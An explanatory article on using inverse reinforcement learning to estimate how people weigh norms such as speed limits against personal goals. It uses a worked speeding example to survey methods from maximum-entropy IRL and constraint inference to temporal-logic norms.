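# Learning trade-offs between collective norms and individual goals with inverse reinforcement learning

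## What does it mean to learn when a norm may give way?

A driver who normally keeps to the speed limit may well break it to get someone to a hospital. Here a norm conflicts with an individual goal. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, whether written (a speed limit) or unwritten (letting other cars merge). An individual goal is whatever the acting person or machine is trying to achieve for itself (here, arriving quickly). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers the values that would explain choices like this one. Researchers have proposed using it to estimate how heavily people weigh a norm against a goal, so that a machine, such as a driverless car or a program that advises a human driver, can make the same trade-off in situations it has not been shown.

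Driverless taxis already carry passengers in emergencies. On 8 December 2025, a woman gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi on her way to the University of California, San Francisco, medical center. According to Transport Topics' *Woman Has Baby in Waymo Self-Driving Taxi in San Francisco*, the company's support staff detected "unusual activity" in the car, called to check on the rider and alerted 911, and the taxi reached the hospital before the emergency services did. Har (2025), in *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi*, reports that Waymo was recalling software that same week after Texas officials documented at least 19 incidents in which its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. A designer therefore has to consider both how to stop cars from breaking norms they should keep and whether a car should ever break one on purpose.

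### Why not write the exceptions down?

The obvious approach is to list the exceptions in advance, and many researchers are working on it. A survey of automated driving and law, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that adds layers of exceptions to base traffic rules. If a car makes an illegal manoeuvre to avoid a crash, the system can log that an emergency exception permitted it. The survey also covers the "rulebooks" of Censi and colleagues, which rank rules by priority, so that an ethical rule overrides a traffic law when the two conflict. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) presents simulated vehicles that can either respect or violate the rules of the road, and keeps those rules as close as possible to the wording of the legal text. An advantage of these systems is that a person can read the exceptions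 before the car acts on them.

Hand-written rules struggle to cover every case. Traffic rules are complicated even without exceptions. As *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, legal duties on the road depend on the scenario and the jurisdiction, and whether a left turn is legal can depend at once on signals, road markings and right-of-way rules. If the designer adds "the car may exceed the limit in a medical emergency", the rule must also settle how far over the limit the car may go, whether it may speed past a school, how serious the emergency must be, and how much time speeding must save. These are questions of degree, which a list of cases handles badly. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) object more generally that rule-based ethical systems cannot reason about any condition that nobody encoded beforehand.

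A designer could instead skip the list and assign a number to everything that matters, such as each minute of delay and each minute above the limit. A reward function is a rule that gives each step such a number, with higher numbers for better steps, and reinforcement learning is the set of methods by which a machine learns through trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is easy to write for some tasks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and contrast it with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is far from clear what the numbers should be. Driving is difficult in the same way, and Abbeel and Ng's influential 2004 paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it as an example of a task in which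 it is hard to say exactly how the things a driver wants should trade off against each other.

Yet drivers who could not state the trade-off make it every day. That is the case for learning it from their choices.

### The problem in formal terms

Most of this work describes the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. It has four main parts:

- states, which for the driver might be the car's position, the traffic and whether someone in the back seat is bleeding
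- actions, such as driving at the limit or above it
- the probabilities of what follows each action in each state
- usually, a reward function

Many versions also include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, though a model of a twenty-minute drive doesn't need one. A policy, such as "speed only in emergencies", is a rule for choosing the agent's action, or mix of actions, in each state.

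IRL reverses reinforcement learning, which goes from the reward function to a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), gave the standard statement of the problem, which is to determine the reward function an actor is optimizing from measurements of the actor's behaviour over time. The paper built on a proposal Russell had made in 1998. It treated the easier case, in which the observer knows the actor's whole policy, and the more realistic one, in which the observer has only a finite set of recorded sequences of situations and actions. Such a sequence is usually called a demonstration, even when the person did not intend to demonstrate anything.

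In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identify the key assumption of IRL, which is that the person acts to get the highest total reward. Later methods assume only that the person does this approximately, but they all need some link between what people do and what they value, or an observer could learn nothing from the behaviour. Even with this assumption, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

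Recovering a reward function is useful because it can help predict what people would do in situations outside the data. Imitation learning, which copies what people do, has the advantage of not assuming that they act optimally, but the copied policy covers only the situations in the data. Rawat and Rust compare IRL with dynamic discrete choice, an older line of work in economics that recovers preferences from behaviour for much the same reason, such as to predict how people would respond to a tax that no government has yet tried. The largest published application of IRL that they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, including how they trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. So the basic approach works at scale for trade-offs among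 a traveller's own goals. Norms are harder to learn, partly because the people who benefit when a driver follows one are mostly outside the car.

A norm can be modeled as a hard or a soft constraint. The agent may never break a hard constraint, whatever the gain, but it may break a soft one and take a penalty. One common formalism, the constrained MDP, covers the hard case by adding a separate cost function and a limit on the total cost. If the limit is zero, the agent may never take a forbidden step. For a soft constraint, the designer or the learning method sets a penalty for each violation and subtracts it from the reward. The norm weight is the penalty that an agent acts as if it attached to breaking the norm, measured on the same scale as its goal, though the driver need not have any such number in mind.

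### A worked example

In this invented example, a driver's regular trip takes 20 minutes at the speed limit. Speeding cuts it to 14 minutes, 10 of them above the limit. Let v be the value of a minute saved, which is 1 on an ordinary trip and 5 in an emergency, and let w be the norm weight, the penalty for each minute above the limit.

Speeding saves 6 minutes, worth 6v, and costs 10w. A driver who always takes the better option therefore speeds when

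6v > 10w

and keeps to the limit when 10w is the larger.

On an ordinary trip, 6v is 6 and the driver obeys the limit, so 10w must be more than 6 and w more than 0.6. In the emergency, 6v is 30 and the driver speeds, so 10w must be less than 30 and w less than 3. An observer can infer from these two choices that each minute above the limit weighs on this driver as much as between 0.6 and 3 minutes of ordinary delay.

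The ordinary trips show that w is above 0.6, but only the emergency gives an upper bound. On ordinary days, a driver who treats the speed limit as a hard constraint behaves exactly like one who would break it to reach a hospital. This is a problem for learning from everyday driving records, because emergencies are rare but provide most of the information about exceptions.

The range is already enough to predict what the driver will do in some new cases. In an emergency on a congested road, the same driver would save only one minute by driving above the limit for 10 minutes. The gain is 5 and the cost is 10w, which is more than 6 for every w in the range, so we can predict that the driver will keep to the limit. A machine that had copied the pattern "speed in emergencies" from the earlier trips would get this wrong and endanger people to save one minute. In other cases, the range is not enough.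 If the driver is late for a job interview and a minute is worth 2, speeding on the original road gains 12, so the driver speeds only if w is below 1.2. The trips observed so far don't show whether w is that low.

The calculation also depends on the observer knowing v. If a minute in the emergency were worth 10 instead of 5, the same choice would put the upper bound on w at 6. In this example, w is also the same for every minute above the speed limit, whether the car is 5 km/h over or 50, on an empty road or outside a school. A serious model would need to let w vary with such factors.

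### Where the idea came from

IRL began as a general tool, with no particular connection to norms. In 2016, Abel and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions. Their agent should follow a single "true" ethical reward function, but it cannot see this function and must learn about it while acting. In one of their two toy problems, a human sends a robot to fetch something from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or about the robot. It can take the short way through the fire, take a slower way round, or ask first, for a small penalty. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask first when there is a fire, although on the values they print, a robot with no idea what its owner prefers would do very slightly better by taking the long way at once (5.7 against at most 5.6). The problem is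 tiny and they solved it by hand, so it shows little more than that the framework can express such dilemmas. They named IRL as one way for such an agent to learn from demonstrations, but left open who should demonstrate and what to do when teachers disagree.

In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) call a system "ethically bounded" if it is free to find its own way to a goal within limits set by ethical principles. One of their everyday examples is a person who wants to drive home as fast as possible while norms and laws limit the speed. They asked how to decide the relative weight of preferences and ethical limits, and the systems they describe leave much of that decision to the designer. One of these systems, a film recommender, learns from a parent's examples which films are suitable for a child, and from feedback which films the child enjoys. The designer then sets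 a parameter that determines how much weight each gets, from following only the parent's examples to following only the child's enjoyment.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, set out to learn from behaviour when a norm gives way. They open with the question of whether people always follow the traffic rules or break the speed limit in an emergency, which they describe as a trade-off between collective norms and personal objectives. They proposed an IRL method that uses demonstrations to estimate a penalty for each kind of constraint violation. In a follow-up, *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) write that such constraints typically come from "morals, norms, or rules". The speeding example only motivated the work, however. The 2021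 experiments used demonstrations from a simulated agent in small grid worlds, and tests with human decision makers were still planned.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

Glazier and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a machine that models human trade-offs. It could mirror human behaviour, or it could draw people's attention to situations where their decisions could be better. But if people's decisions sometimes need correcting, a machine that mirrors them faithfully will sometimes copy their mistakes. In the example, a w of 0.7 describes a driver who comes close to speeding on every ordinary trip. An IRL method can recover that value perfectly even if it is lower than it should be.

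Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against having a robot adopt a human's reward function as its own. For example, people's behaviour in the morning reveals a desire for coffee, but the robot should not want coffee itself. They propose that the robot serve the human's reward instead. This solves the coffee problem but helps less with the speed limit, because a car that faithfully serves the driver's trade-off also imposes it on people crossing the road. Rossi and Mattei also question whether human values suit machines at all, because machines have abilities people lack and do not feel the guilt or empathy that supports human ethical behaviour.

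IRL addresses the factual question of how people trade off a norm against their own goals. It needs demonstrations, a model of the situation and an assumption about how people choose, and an error in any of these can make its answer wrong. Whether a machine may make the same trade-off is a question of justification, which would remain even if the estimate of w were exact. Answering it requires reasons that do not come from the demonstrations, such as how the practice affects other people and who has the authority to permit it.

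## How can the cost of breaking a norm be recovered from behaviour?

The driver in the worked example always took the better option, so two choices were enough to place the norm weight w between 0.6 and 3. Real drivers are less consistent, and the same person on the same road may keep to the limit on most days and speed on a few. If that person always took the better option, only w = 0.6, where the two options tie, could explain this behaviour. To learn w from such a record, an observer needs a model in which people usually, but not always, pick the better option. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed such a model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and much of the later work on constraints builds on it.

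### Maximum-entropy IRL

The method starts by describing each path, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions such as one trip, through a list of features. A feature is any measurable quantity that might matter to the person. Two will do for the driver: minutes on the road and minutes above the limit. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its feature totals,

reward(path) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

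where each f is a total and each θ is an unknown weight. In the speeding example the weights are −v and −w. On an ordinary day, when v is 1, the lawful 20-minute trip has a reward of −20 and the 14-minute speeding trip has a reward of −14 − 10w.

Many sets of weights fit the same behaviour, even all zeros, which make every path optimal. Abbeel and Ng had dealt with this by looking for a policy whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's, but many different mixtures of behaviour can pass that test too. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Of all the distributions over paths that match the observed averages, the principle selects the most even one, because any other would build in a preference that the data do not support. The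 result is a short formula:

P(path) = exp(reward(path)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The person can still take a bad path, but the worse it is, the less likely they are to take it. Later versions multiply the reward by a rationality parameter, β, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person gets closer to always picking the best path. In the formula above, β is 1.

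It remains to find the weights that make the recorded paths as probable as possible. A computer can do this by repeated small adjustments, because the gradient (the direction in which to change each weight) has a convenient form:

gradient = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

Both terms are averages per path. If the model predicts more minutes above the limit than drivers actually spend there, the procedure lowers the weight on that feature, which makes the penalty larger. The adjustments stop when the two averages match. Ziebart and colleagues note that the problem is convex when each action has only one possible outcome, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

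If the person's true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, matching the averages ensures that the learned policy earns exactly as much of that reward as the person did, even if the learned weights are wrong. This helps if the aim is to drive as well as the demonstrator on the same roads, but it is less helpful for learning w, because a wrong value can go unnoticed until the machine encounters a situation where the trade-off is different.

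Most of the computation goes into the expected totals. A city has too many possible routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues use two sweeps. A backward sweep from the destination adds up, for each state, the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from there, which gives the probability of each action. A forward sweep from the starting point uses these probabilities to calculate how often the driver is expected to visit each state. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the exact calculation is generally intractable, so they use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

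### The speeding driver again

Suppose now that the driver speeds on 10% of ordinary trips, and fix β at 1. With only two possible paths, Z cancels out of the comparison:

P(speeding) / P(keeping to the limit) = exp(6 − 10w)

The observed ratio is 1 to 9. So 6 − 10w equals ln(1/9), which is about −2.2, and w is about 0.82.

Following the gradient gives the same value of w. With w at 0, the model predicts that the driver will speed on almost every trip and spend an average of 9.98 minutes above the limit. The recorded average is only 1 minute (10 minutes on one trip in ten), so w has to rise. The predicted average falls to 5 minutes when w is 0.6 and to 0.18 minutes when w is 1, and it matches the recorded average when w is 0.82.

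This estimate falls inside the earlier range, but it required no emergency, and it gives a probability for each new case:

| Situation | Gain from speeding | Cost (10w) | Predicted share of trips with speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 6 | 8.2 | 10% (as observed) |
| Late for an interview | 12 | 8.2 | 98% |
| Emergency, open road | 30 | 8.2 | almost 100% |
| Emergency, congested road | 5 | 8.2 | 4% |

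The range of 0.6 to 3 left open whether the driver would speed for the interview, whereas the estimate implies that the driver almost certainly will. The estimate is more precise because it assumes that the frequency of a choice shows how close the options are in value. Changing the frequency has little effect on the estimate; w would be 0.89 if the driver sped on 5% of trips and 0.74 at 20%. The assumed value of time matters far more. If an ordinary minute were worth 2 instead of 1, speeding on 10% of trips would give a w of 1.42. If β were unknown, we could infer from the 10% only that w is above 0.6.

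### Learning from taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tried their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments. Each route had 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they learned the weights from a fifth of the remaining trips and used them to predict the routes of the other 7,403.

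On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the real one by distance, compared with 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. The prediction matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of the trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route model. The next-best model, which assigns probabilities to the actions at each junction instead of to whole routes, reached 77.7% and 50.8%. That margin is small but statistically significant.

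Modelling drivers' choices at each junction, rather than among whole routes, can distort what an observer infers about their preferences. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, only because of where the roads fork. An observer who fitted the junction-by-junction model to drivers on such a network could mistake an effect of the street layout for a preference for one kind of road.

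The taxi study showed that a computer could learn weights from a large body of real, imperfect behaviour. But it did not measure any norm weight, because its 22 features describe roads and turns, and none records whether a driver broke a rule. A study of speeding would need at least one more feature, such as minutes spent above the limit, and GPS records accurate enough to measure it.

### Inferring prohibitions

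If the driver never speeds in the record, the observed number of minutes above the limit is zero, but the model's expected number is above zero for every finite w, so gradient updates keep increasing w without bound. The natural reading is that this driver treats the speed limit as a hard constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for finding such constraints.

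The method assumes that the observer already knows the goal reward, such as "minimize time to the goal", and has a model of the environment that lacks the constraints. For example, a general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never exceed 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. The method treats both limits as constraints and cannot distinguish a norm from a weak engine, so anyone who uses it to learn norms has to supply that distinction.

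If someone takes the long way round when a shortcut is available, something probably rules out the shortcut. Scobee and Sastry keep Ziebart's formula but assign zero probability to any path that breaks a constraint. Each added constraint removes paths from the sum Z, which makes the remaining paths more likely. The most likely constraint therefore excludes the paths with the most total probability without excluding any path that a demonstrator took.

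Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything that nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding constraints one at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, action or feature. The algorithm adds the most likely candidate, recalculates the probabilities and repeats until a new constraint barely improves the fit. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution of paths matches the observed one and grows as the two differ more. Choosing constraints one at a time may miss the best combination, but they prove that the chosen constraints always remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

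The algorithm was tested on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where an agent travels from one corner to another and tries to keep its path short. From 100 demonstrations, it recovered constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely move that way even if allowed. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the algorithm fitted the data closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

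In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry first learned a reward from people crossing the empty space, then looked for constraints that would explain the new paths. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle. It also marked three empty squares as forbidden and missed some of the obstacle's squares, although the constraints it did find made visits to the missed squares unlikely.

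For norms, the main weakness is that the algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. A single speeding trip rules out a speed limit as an explanation, so the algorithm could never learn one from the driver who speeds on 10% of trips. Scobee and Sastry recognized this and suggested that future work allow for constraints that people occasionally violate.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidate constraints with a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean "allowed". Training alternates between teaching an agent to pursue the known goal under the current constraints and updating the network based on how the agent's paths differ from the expert's. The training objective also rewards values near 1, which keeps the constraints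 few. The method can handle continuous movement and doesn't require a model of how the environment responds to actions, but it does need a simulator in which to train the agent.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether constraints carry over from one agent to another, reasoning that some constraints, such as speed limits, belong to the environment and apply to everyone. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line. They then imposed it on a different robot with a different task, and on the original robot with two of its legs disabled. Both new agents did as well as an expert. Two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the agents earned less reward than an agent with no constraints, so the absence of violations doesn't show that a learner has identified the right norms.

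This work still covered only hard constraints, and its formula holds exactly only when actions have certain outcomes.

### From prohibitions to penalties

The method of Glazier and colleagues removes both restrictions. They call it MESC-IRL, for "max entropy inverse soft-constraint" IRL. It splits the reward that the demonstrator pursues into a part the observer knows and a part the observer has to learn:

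R_C = R_N − R_R

R_N is the known goal reward, R_R is the unknown penalty for violations, and R_C is the combination that explains the behaviour. All three are weighted sums of the same features, so their weights subtract in the same way as the rewards: ω_C = ω_N − ω_R. The grids have 92 features: one for each of the 81 cells, one for each of the eight directions of movement, and three for the colour of a cell (blue, green or none). A penalty can therefore apply to a particular cell, a direction of movement, or a cell colour.

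Ziebart's gradient shows how to adjust ω_C. Since ω_N is fixed, raising a penalty lowers ω_C by the same amount, and the sign of the gradient flips:

gradient for ω_R = expected feature totals − observed feature totals

In the driver example above, w followed this rule, rising as long as the model's expected minutes over the limit exceeded the recorded minutes. The known goal reward also sets the scale, so the learned penalty is in the goal's units, such as minutes of ordinary delay, and the designer doesn't have to choose it by hand. Glazier and colleagues adapt a later form of the maximum-entropy model designed for environments with uncertain outcomes.

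They also convert each penalty into what they describe as the probability that a step is forbidden. They want such a number in order to compare environments with different reward scales, and to compare their results with those of methods that learn hard constraints. The formula is

ζ = sigmoid((R_R − σ) / σ)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The spread σ combines the standard deviation of the rewards without the penalties, σ_N, and with them, σ_C, as the square root of (σ_N² + σ_C²) / 2. A penalty equal to σ gives a ζ of 0.5, and a penalty twice that size gives 0.73.

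It is doubtful that ζ should be called a probability. A step with no penalty still gets a ζ of 0.27, though ζ was meant to be small for small penalties. The formula also leaves out the number of demonstrations, so a given penalty gets the same ζ whether it comes from five trips or five thousand. If a driver cares slightly about a minor norm on every trip, the penalty would be small and well supported by the data, yet ζ would be low. In effect, ζ measures how large a penalty is compared with the other rewards. The penalty itself is more useful for describing a trade-off between a norm and a goal.

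### How well did MESC-IRL work?

Glazier and colleagues evaluated the method on 9-by-9 grids modelled on Scobee and Sastry's. The penalty is 4 for a straight step, 4 times the square root of 2 (about 5.7) for a diagonal step, and 50 for each violation. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. Except in the deterministic tests, each action has a 10% chance of failing and producing a random move.

The first test compared MESC-IRL with Scobee and Sastry's method on a single deterministic grid with hard constraints, using 10 independent sets of 100 demonstrations. To turn penalties into prohibitions, Glazier and colleagues counted a step as forbidden when ζ was at least 0.6, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4σ. According to the 2021 paper, MESC-IRL did better than the older method with few demonstrations and about equally well with more. A threshold above 0.7 produced fewer false constraints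 but matched the demonstrated behaviour less closely. They chose 0.6 because it worked best on this test, and compared the results with those of the best version of the older method.

The second test covered soft constraints. Each random grid had six blue cells, six green cells and six penalized cells, with the start and goal at least eight moves apart. There were again 10 sets of 100 demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the method inferred fewer false constraints and its paths came closer to the demonstrated ones, both with and without action failures. When a constraint counted as false only if its estimated ζ exceeded the true one by more than 0.2, the method almost never inferred a false one.

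These results are good for this problem, but the problem is easier than it looks. The penalty for one violation equals the penalty for twelve and a half straight steps. On a grid only nine cells wide, a detour will nearly always add less than that, so a penalty of 50 works almost like a prohibition, and most violations in the demonstrations probably came from failed actions. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the case that motivates the research, in which someone breaks a norm on purpose because the goal is worth it. The measures also didn't include a direct comparison of the learned penalties with the true value of 50, which would matter most to anyone estimating a norm weight.

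The source of the demonstrations also limits the evidence. In 2021, Glazier and colleagues tested ways of combining a goal-seeking policy with a norm-following one, using 200 demonstrations per grid from an optimal planner that knew the true penalties. They do not describe a different source for their tests of constraint learning. People are inconsistent in ways that an optimal planner is not. The planner's choices are also less informative about the penalties, because they stay the same over a wide range of values. The driver's speeding on 10% of trips helped to locate w, whereas a planner would speed always or never, except at a tie.

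The 2021 version also reported how often the method missed a constraint, and found that it rarely underestimated the ones that existed. The 2022 version leaves these figures out for two reasons. Scobee and Sastry had counted only false constraints, so doing the same made the comparison direct. Counting missed constraints could also mislead, because no method can discover a forbidden cell in a corner that no sensible path goes near. However, a machine that later has to travel to that corner will break the norm because it never learned the constraint. A fairer measure that still captures this danger would count only the missed constraints on sensible routes, including routes to new destinations.

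In the third test, Glazier and colleagues examined whether learned constraints help in a new environment. They learned constraints from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the coloured cells and the penalized cells, and provided 50 demonstrations on the new grid. One learner began with the constraints from the first grid and another began with none. Over 50 repetitions, the learner with prior constraints improved faster, earned more reward and came closer to the demonstrated behaviour. Some advantage was to be expected, since it had the benefit of twice as many demonstrations. The result still supports attaching penalties to features, because a penalty on blue cells remains useful after the blue cells move, whereas a penalty on one particular cell does not.

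The learner had the correct goal reward in all of these tests, but an observer of real people would have to estimate it. Glazier and colleagues list unknown goal rewards as a problem for future work.

### Penalties, budgets and plain IRL

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn soft constraints in a different sense, meaning constraints that the expert satisfies on average. For example, an expert may use no more than 3 units of energy per trip on average, but exceed that on single trips. Gaurav and colleagues argue that hard constraints are inadequate where outcomes are uncertain, because an agent can rarely reduce the chance of a violation to zero.

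The two senses lead to different predictions for the speeding driver. Either a penalty of 0.82 per minute or a budget averaging 1 minute per trip could explain why the driver spends an average of 1 minute per trip above the limit. Suppose a relative falls ill and the driver has to rush to the hospital every week. Under the penalty, the driver speeds on those trips and drives as before on the others. Under the budget, each hospital trip uses up 10 minutes, so the driver has to speed less on other trips. A budget may suit limits on noise or emissions, where the total does the harm. For a speed limit, the penalty seems more natural, since an emergency on one day doesn't change how dangerous speeding is on another.

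Gaurav and colleagues' procedure alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint. Each adjustment gives the policies found so far the highest possible cost while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. They prove that an idealized version converges to the expert's behaviour, provided that only one policy earns the expert's reward. The practical version lacks that guarantee, but it converged in their experiments, which covered simulated environments, robotics and real highway driving. Like Glazier and colleagues, they assume the goal reward is known, because they say it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward, or both.

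By 2024 this line of work was known as inverse constrained reinforcement learning and had its own survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which defines the task as inferring the implicit constraints that expert agents adhere to. That definition fits a driver who always obeys the speed limit better than one who sometimes speeds. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the usual distinction that IRL learns the reward, while constraint learning takes it as given.

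That contrast now looks less important. Many constraint learners repeatedly solve a full constrained problem during learning. But *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, NeurIPS 2024) showed that for a broad class of constraints, the task reduces to ordinary IRL. The project's own summary, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, reports that in simulation the simpler approach, with a few practical changes, performed as well as the specialized methods or better. MESC-IRL already fits this pattern, since it amounts to maximum-entropy IRL with the known part of the reward subtracted.

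*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether constraints can be embedded in the reward and recovered with a classic IRL algorithm. Whether a learner treats a norm as a penalty or a prohibition matters because ordinary trips, as the worked example showed, cannot distinguish a driver who would never speed from one who would speed to reach a hospital. After 1,000 ordinary trips without speeding, a learner that favours small penalties might estimate w at 1.3, which implies speeding on about one in 1,100 ordinary trips and almost certainly in an emergency. A learner that looks for prohibitions would predict that the driver never speeds, even in an emergency.

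## Can norms stay explicit rules while their weights are learned?

The methods described so far turn a norm into a number. In the worked example, the speed limit became a penalty of 0.82 for each minute the driver spent above it, and the calculation used nothing else about the rule. Researchers at Tufts University argue that a machine should keep the rule itself as a sentence it can consult, and learn from behaviour only how much the rule counts when it conflicts with others.

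### What a reward leaves out

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued against using IRL to teach norms in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. They claimed that step-by-step rewards miss norms about sequences of events, are hard for people to interpret, and transfer poorly to new settings.

Norms about sequences of actions are hard to encode in the reward of an ordinary MDP, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For instance, where two lanes merge, many drivers let one car in and then drive on. After letting a car in, a driver may see the same scene as before, with another car waiting, but should now go instead of yielding. A reward based only on the scene cannot make yielding best the first time and going best the second, so the driver would yield either to every car or to none.

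Arnold and colleagues prove the point with a three-state example. The agent can enter the middle state from either side, and two norms require it to leave by the opposite side. For any reward function of this kind, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state earns the maximum reward, so no such function can enforce the norms. They put the failure rate at 50%, but in their example an agent without memory can do no better than that, and only by choosing at random. An agent that always leaves by the same side breaks a norm on almost every visit.

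One reply to this objection is to add memory to the state, such as a yes-or-no entry for "I have already let a car in". Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that a designer who knows what the machine must remember practically knows the norm already. Storing the entire history doesn't help either, because the machine would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalize. They grant that a program might learn what to remember together with the reward. The objection therefore applies more to plain IRL than to rewards in general. It also doesn't apply to the speeding example, since a program can penalize each minute above the limit as it happens.

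Kasenberg and colleagues support their argument with a simulation in which a care robot must give care if and only if the patient's latest signal was consent. At each step, the patient consents with 10% probability, withdraws consent with 10% probability, and otherwise gives no signal. A standard IRL program learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. The robot then acted wrongly on 30% to 70% of steps in every one of 500 trials.

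They attribute this to missing memory, but the set-up suggests that the cause is the form of the reward. The robot can observe whether it gave care on the previous step, so it could follow the norm by obeying any signal and otherwise repeating its last action. The program appears to have attached rewards only to states, and in this small world the next state depends on the robot's action but not on the current state. With such rewards, the same action is best in every state, whatever the patient has signalled. A reward that also depended on the action could have produced the right behaviour, so the three-state proof is better evidence for the objection.

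How easy a reward is to read depends on the features it is built from. A neural network is opaque, and so is a list of penalties for 81 separate grid cells, but a penalty on "minutes above the limit" is about as legible as the rule it stands for. Somebody has to name these features, and Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their own approach similarly relies on a predefined set of facts, such as "the light is red".

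Much the same is true of new settings. Arnold and colleagues point out that an IRL learner cannot choose which situations it observes, and that people have norms partly so that nobody has to try a forbidden action to learn that it is bad. But the MESC-IRL transfer test showed that penalties on named features carry over, and written norms carry over only where the same basic facts apply.

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) argues that agents trained on rewards never form principles, and so cannot reason with them, trade them off or cite them to justify a violation. The claim about trade-offs is too strong. A penalty on a named feature lets an agent weigh a norm against its goals, and a program that uses one could report that speeding incurred a penalty of 8.2 and earned a reward of 30. But that report only compares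 two numbers. With written rules, a program can also check whether two rules contradict each other, name the one it broke, and be corrected in words, which matters if people will demand reasons from it.

Scheutz and Little's own learner keeps explicit rules but has no weights. If demonstrators always take the same action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory there. If they take different actions, it treats each as permitted, and it forbids any action it has never seen. They tested it on walking to the shopping baskets in a simulated supermarket. From 1,000 demonstrations, it found a single obligatory action in 278 of 349 positions. It then completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while ordinary reinforcement learning needed about 1,500 rounds to do well. A maximum-entropy IRL program took about 50 hours to learn a reward for the same task. The drawback of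 this speed, as Scheutz and Little acknowledge, is that "obligatory" often means only that the demonstrator happened to walk that way. The learner would also treat speeding as permitted without qualification if it watched a driver who speeds on one trip in ten.

Explicit rules also don't protect a learner from bad teachers. Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shopper who can buy a $60 trinket for $30 or steal it, with a penalty of 100 if caught. With these figures, stealing is the better choice whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. An IRL program that watches such a shopper will learn to steal, and so will a learner that treats whatever it sees as permitted.

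### Writing norms in temporal logic

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, keep the rules and learn the weights. They write each norm in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about how events unfold step by step. Its building blocks are facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the light is red". Ordinary logic joins these with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and LTL adds words for time:

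- **Always**: "always (at or below the limit)" forbids speeding at every step.
- **Eventually**: "eventually (at the hospital)" requires the car to get there at some point, without saying when.
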